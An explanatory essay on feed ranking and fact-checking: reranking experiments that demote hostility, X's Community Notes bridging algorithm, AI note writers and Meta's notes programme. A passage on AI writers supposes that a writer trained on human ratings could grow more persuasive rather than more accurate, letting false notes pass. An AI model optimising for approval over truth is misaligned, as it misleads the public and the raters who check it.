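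Both experiments used browser extensions, which don't need a platform's permission but can't change the feed in a phone app, where most people use social media. In the second experiment, the extension worked with the top 30 to 50 items the platform had selected, though some rankers could add others. Neither experiment could show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. Stray, Baker and colleagues expect larger benefits in that case, because journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively. But some would probably learn to express the same contempt in polite words that the classifier doesn't recognise.

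Only a platform can test a change on everyone in a region, or follow how writers respond. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports that platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access and collaboration. The companies' own accounts only partly make up for this. KGI's *Measuring Risk II* (2026) compared the risk assessments that Snap and YouTube published under EU law with documents from US lawsuits. The assessments mostly discussed risks from content and users, while the court documents showed that people inside the companies had also considered risks from product design, including the recommenders.

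A useful rule would require large platforms to keep a random group of users on the old ranking whenever they make a major change, and to let outside researchers compare the groups on outcomes chosen in advance. The researchers could then find effects that nobody could see in a single feed. For the hostility term, the outcomes should include whether users become less hostile and how often the term demotes people who quote abuse aimed at them.

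### Steering public attention

Critics object that ranking by values lets a few people steer what the public pays attention to. The results of Piccardi and colleagues support this worry, because the same tool made some people warmer towards their opponents and others colder. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. A platform's owner could use such a tool in either direction before an election, and most users might never know.

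Chenyan Jia, who helped to run the experiment, told Northeastern University that the researchers moved posts down the feed instead of removing them because of possible concerns about censorship. Readers could still scroll down to the posts, but people whose feeds demoted polarising posts saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. For most readers, then, demotion had much the same effect as removal.

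A hostility term can also favour one side without anyone intending it. Suppose a council demolishes a block of flats, and the former residents write furious posts while the council publishes a calm statement. A ranker that demotes moral outrage, as one of the five did, would show the statement to more people. Stray, Baker and colleagues want to make conflict constructive rather than suppress it, but a classifier that scores tone doesn't measure whether the anger is justified. A platform could check for this bias by comparing how many people see complaints and official replies under different values of λ.

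The usual reply is that ranking by engagement is also a choice. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* argues that a recommender has to rank by something. A rule against promoting falsehoods, for example, doesn't determine which true stories a news recommender should show. X currently weights a predicted reply ten times as heavily as a predicted like, and users didn't vote on that ratio. Even showing posts chronologically favours whoever posts most often.

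This reply is correct, but it shows only that somebody has to choose, not that a company's staff should. Engagement also responds to what each user does, an advantage its critics tend to overlook, while a single hostility term applies the same judgement to everyone. The best case for adding the term is that a feed affects people other than its reader, such as neighbours who are hurt by insults the reader enjoys.

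That suggests giving different decisions to different people. Users should decide whether they see horror at night, because that choice affects hardly anyone else. A panel that includes people who are often targeted by abuse has a better claim to decide how far to demote insults than the company or the individual reader. The platform has to refuse some requests. The man who threatened his former partner could ask a feed tool, in plain language, to show him every post that mentions her, and a system built only to respect its user's values would help him find her.

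The platform could publish the weight on hostility, whoever sets it, along with the results of tests at higher and lower settings. Users and researchers could then debate the specific number and its effects.

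## Can people and algorithms judge truthfulness together?

X already lets its users decide which corrections appear under posts, while a public panel that sets the weight on hostility is still only an idea. In X's Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading and rate each other's notes. An algorithm then uses the ratings to select which notes everyone sees, and the post stays up whether or not a note is shown.

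### How the algorithm scores a note

At first X counted votes and displayed a note if at least 84% of raters found it helpful. Contributors tended to approve of notes from their own political side and reject those from the other, so a large enough camp could decide the result by itself. In February 2022 X switched to bridging, which favours content that is rated well by people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model, which predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

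r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The first term, μ, is a general average, iᵤ is the rater's leniency and iₙ is the note's own helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's to measure how well they match. Each viewpoint is a position on a line, so the product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The model isn't given labels for who is on the left or the right. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, it learns whichever positions best account for the differences in how people vote.

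Only iₙ counts as the note's score. The note appears if iₙ is at least 0.40 and fails if it is −0.08 or less. A note with a score in between gets the label "needs more ratings".

Suppose a post says the town's library costs £2 million a year, and two contributors write notes on it. One writes, "The council has been lying about this for years." The other writes, "This figure includes a one-off roof repair," and links to the accounts. Of the 100 raters, 90 oppose closing the library and 10 support it. We place the opponents at +1 and the supporters at −1, ignore leniency and set μ to 0.3.

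All the opponents like the first note and all the supporters reject it, so in the model 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0, which gives iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = 0.5. In each camp, 80% like the second note, so its viewpoint term is zero and iₙ = 0.5.

| Note | Overall approval | fₙ | iₙ | Under the old vote | Under bridging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lying for years" | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 | Displayed | Not displayed |
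| "Roof repair" | 80% | 0 | 0.5 | Not displayed | Displayed |

The real model estimates all these values together from millions of ratings and pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. The threshold of 0.40 dates from the 2022 paper, and research from November 2026 still uses it. But X has since added other models and checks, so a score of 0.40 in this basic model no longer guarantees that a note appears. According to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), one of the checks requires fₙ to be between −0.5 and 0.5, which the note about lying would also fail.

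### Accuracy, sharing and delay

The notes that X displays seem to be mostly accurate, at least on COVID-19 and vaccines. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Allen and colleagues, who found that 97% of the notes they examined on these topics were entirely accurate. The figure could easily be lower for rumours about last night's vote count, where note writers have no large scientific literature to draw on.

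It is less clear that bridging selects better notes than voting did. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) asked ten independent evaluators to judge 80 notes from before the switch and 80 from after. The later notes averaged a higher score, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference could have been due to chance. Contributors became less sharply divided into two camps, even though the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Other changes at X during those months may have contributed to both results.

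Notes also reduce sharing. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, cite Slaughter and colleagues' finding that reposts fall by 46% after a note appears. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average, and that the posts' authors were more likely to delete them.

These effects matter less if the note appears late. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours, while half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. If the remaining reposts keep halving every six hours, only about 5% are still to come after 26 hours, and cutting those by 46% prevents about 2% of the total. A note that appeared after one hour would prevent about 41%. The average includes some very slow notes, so many notes prevent more than 2%, but speed matters more than a small improvement in wording.

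X notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post before it received a note. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* reported in July 2026 that X would start sending them direct messages. These alerts may correct some people's beliefs, but they can't reach those who read the post without interacting with it.

Andreou and Sirivianos calculated from X's public data that it had published only 10.85% of notes by June 2026. Raters didn't necessarily reject the rest, since 54% of the notes still waiting for a result that month had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for display. The shortage of ratings also affects smaller languages. X published only 7.76% of notes in Greek, but they estimate that the share would be 11.68% if Greek notes received as many ratings as others. Recruiting more Greek raters would therefore probably help more than changing the formula.

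A post without a note may even gain credibility from notes on other posts. Andreou and Sirivianos cite experiments by Pennycook and colleagues in which warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. If readers of X react the same way, a system that leaves most misleading posts without notes could make some of them more believable.

### Who can keep a note from appearing

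A single left-right scale can't represent every disagreement. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings, they found a second dimension, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. For example, two conservatives might disagree about a note that cites a public health agency because only one trusts the agency.

X publishes notes much less often when they cause this second kind of disagreement. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, and their scores were low whether the model used one dimension or two. But a sound note about vaccines could fail because people who distrust health agencies reject its source,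 and X's model would only give it a low helpfulness score.

The model might also find a dimension that has little to do with politics. Meta's Oversight Board raised this problem when it examined the company's plans to use community notes in other countries. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, gives the example of contributors whose ratings depend on their support for a popular footballer. Agreement between his fans and his critics is little evidence that a note bridges a religious conflict.

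Organised raters can exploit the need for agreement. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The person behind the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and it lost its status after about a day. The campaign may not have caused this, but the journalists found at least 20 similar appeals from that channel and one other. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes a model that accounts for differences in the quality of people's ratings, whereas X's model gives raters equal influence after adjusting for ideology. The change might weaken such campaigns, but only if the measure of quality doesn't reward conformity.

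### Agreement and truth

Agreement between opponents is evidence that a note is acceptable to both sides. Whether it is also evidence of truth depends on how they make mistakes. Suppose a note is as likely to be true as false, and that each camp approves 70% of true notes and 30% of false ones. If one camp approves it, the chance that it is true rises to 70%. If both approve and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance is

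0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84%

If the camps always make the same mistakes, the second approval leaves the chance at 70%. For example, everyone in town may believe that a local family donated the library, when the records show that the council bought it. Both camps would then approve a note that repeats the legend and reject one that corrects it.

True notes also fail when one side dislikes them. Andreou and Sirivianos cite work by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who compared the model's estimates of viewpoints with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found too few notes on polarising posts around recent elections. False claims can do a lot of damage during elections, when supporters have the strongest reasons to reject corrections.

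Contributors also have an incentive to follow the consensus. New contributors can't write notes until they have earned enough "rating impact", which reflects how well their ratings match the eventual result. Someone who thinks an unpopular note is correct therefore has a reason to rate it as unhelpful or not rate it at all. Bertani and colleagues suggest that negative ratings may also be an easier way to earn impact, because finding one flaw takes less work than checking whether the sources support a note.

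Within these limits, notes can be very useful for misleading posts that contain no false statement. For example, a note on the post about deaths after vaccination at the clinic could give the number of deaths to expect in any week. But the method is useless for the comment about the curtains, because raters wouldn't know about the earlier threat, and a public note explaining it would draw attention to the woman's new home.

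### AI writers and human raters

More writers could produce notes faster and on more posts. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting both people and LLMs write notes while only people rate them. X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025. When users request a note or ask Grok whether a post is true, X can add the post to a feed for the AI writers. Anyone can apply to run an AI writer, and X labels its notes as AI-generated.

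A new AI writer first has to pass automatic checks on 50 notes. Nearly all of its links must work, nearly all its notes must be free of abuse, and enough of them must address the post's claims without adding opinion. None of these checks establishes whether a note is true. After that, its daily allowance depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes found helpful − notes found unhelpful) / all notes

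If 14 of 100 notes succeed, 4 fail and the rest remain undecided, the rate is 10% and the writer can submit up to 50 notes a day. At 20%, it can submit up to 500.

The most productive AI writer is the Community Writer, which X's own team built. Its software picks posts that seem likely to get a successful note, and Grok models research them and draft the notes. Other models reject weak drafts, for instance by comparing a picture in the post with the one in the cited source. The system also deletes a submitted note if early ratings, sometimes as few as three, suggest it will fail.

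Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones in June 2026. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people, so each covered posts the other missed. X was displaying 86% more notes a day by September than just before AI writers joined. These figures come from the team that runs the system, but X publishes the ratings, so outsiders can check much of the work.

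In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes, using more than 108,000 ratings. On average, raters across the political range rated the AI notes more positively, though the difference was smallest among those on the right. But X displayed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes. The AI usually wrote later because it had to wait for users to flag a post, and later notes collect fewer ratings.

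To allow for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18 for the human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating in 71% of comparisons and rated the AI note higher in 54% of the rest.

Raters also tagged why they liked or disliked a note. They were more likely to credit the AI's notes with good sources and less likely to call them biased, but the tags don't show that raters found fewer mistakes in them. When raters criticised a note, they marked it as incorrect 24% of the time if the AI wrote it and 23% if a person did. They said the AI's notes weren't needed in 37% of these cases, often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim, compared with 26% for people's notes.

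Too many AI notes could use up human raters' time. Suppose volunteers give 1,000 ratings a day to 100 notes, or ten each. If AI adds another 100 notes and the volunteers spread their ratings evenly, each note gets five and none reaches the usual minimum for display. X's allowances are meant to prevent this, and they seem to be working for the Community Writer, which used only 22% of all ratings. It is less certain that they would stop someone who ran many accounts, each with a decent hit rate.

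Persuasive but false notes are harder to guard against. Suppose AI writers submit 950 true notes and 50 false ones. If raters approve 12% of the true notes and 4% of the false ones, X displays 114 true notes and two false ones, so fewer than 2% are false. If the writers learn to make false notes as convincing as true ones, raters approve 12% of both, and 5% of displayed notes are false, the same share as if X displayed every submission. X trains its writer on what people found helpful, so experts need to check regularly whether the writer's notes are becoming more accurate or only more persuasive.

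Human raters are a weaker safeguard if they ask an AI for the answer. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human notes cited Grok. A contributor who uses Grok to check a note that Grok wrote may repeat Grok's mistake and approve the note. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* points out that Musk has said he is making Grok "less woke". Even if every rater is independent, the company that owns X has a lot of influence over which corrections they can rate.

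In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes an AI writer whose notes she approves before they go to raters. She found that accurate, neutrally worded notes could still fail to win enough approval, and that AI had trouble finding reliable evidence about new local rumours. For example, a video of a poll worker may spread before any official has explained what it shows.

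### Meta's version

Meta began testing its own Community Notes in the United States in March 2025, initially using X's algorithm, and replaced its American fact-checking programme with them. Notes can be up to 500 characters and must include a link, according to Engadget's *Facebook, Instagram and Threads will start testing Community Notes on March 18*. Under the old programme, Meta often demoted posts that fact-checkers had rated false, but a note does not affect a post's reach or its author's income.

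The programme started slowly. Meta published about 900 notes in the first six months, and its September 2025 update put the share of proposed notes that were published at about 6%, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*. By September 2026 Meta claimed 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million Americans had seen one in July. Mündges (2026) objects in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that these numbers are little evidence of effectiveness. They amount to about one note for every 28 contributors, and they don't show how many false posts went without a note or how late the notes came.

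In one outside check, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Contributors may have corrected other posts that the website didn't cover, so the figure doesn't measure the share of all falsehoods they caught. Notes also appeared on politicians' posts in the November midterms, the first nationwide vote since Meta dropped its American fact-checkers, but they weren't always fact checks, according to *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

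Meta is now testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. In March, the Oversight Board had advised it to exclude, or be very cautious about, countries that have repressive regimes, are in armed conflict or are approaching major elections. Contributors in such countries may fear harassment or punishment, and the Board also wants evidence that Meta can protect their privacy. If government supporters can rate notes safely and critics can't, the bridging algorithm will have ratings from only one side.

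### The case for professional fact-checkers

The best argument for professional fact-checkers is that they can start with the claims most likely to hurt someone. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, says in *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution* that it considers harm when choosing what to check, unlike the notes systems of X and Meta. Professionals can also ring a hospital or an election office, and publish an unwelcome finding without waiting for opposing camps to approve it.

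Fact-checkers' work can reach a huge number of posts when a platform uses it. In the six months when Meta published 900 notes in the US, fact-checkers enabled it to label about 35 million Facebook posts in the EU, according to an International Fact-Checking Network figure that The Decoder repeats. Software can attach one finding to many copies of a claim, so the comparison reflects how Meta distributes labels more than how quickly fact-checkers work. Meta could attach a note to copies of a post in the same way.

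Supporters of notes can answer that a correct label does little for people who distrust whoever wrote it. Bertani and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which about half of Americans, and many more Republicans than Democrats, thought fact-checkers were biased, though this doesn't prove that they were. People who would reject a professional's verdict may accept a correction that their political allies also found helpful. Notes also explain what is wrong with a particular post, and Miller and colleagues cite research by Drolsbach and colleagues in which people trusted such explanations more than generic warnings. Volunteers cost less than professionals, and Andreou and Sirivianos cite evidence that a small, politically balanced crowd can match professionals on contested political news.

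The two methods overlap because contributors often rely on professionals' work. Li and Bakker's AI writer did so even more than people. It cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% of human notes, and the fact-checking site Snopes in 3.9%, compared with 0.7%. A platform that stops paying fact-checkers because it has notes may therefore leave its contributors with fewer sources to cite.

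A sensible division of the work would depend on how much harm a delay could do. If a video tells teenagers that milk cures an overdose, a doctor or fact-checker should be able to label it immediately, and contributors can improve the wording later. In the argument about the library's budget, waiting a few hours for both camps to accept a note does less harm and may produce a correction that more people believe. Platforms could also pay professionals to check a random sample of displayed notes, and of well-sourced notes that never appeared, to find out how often contributors agree on an inaccurate note or fail to agree on an accurate one.
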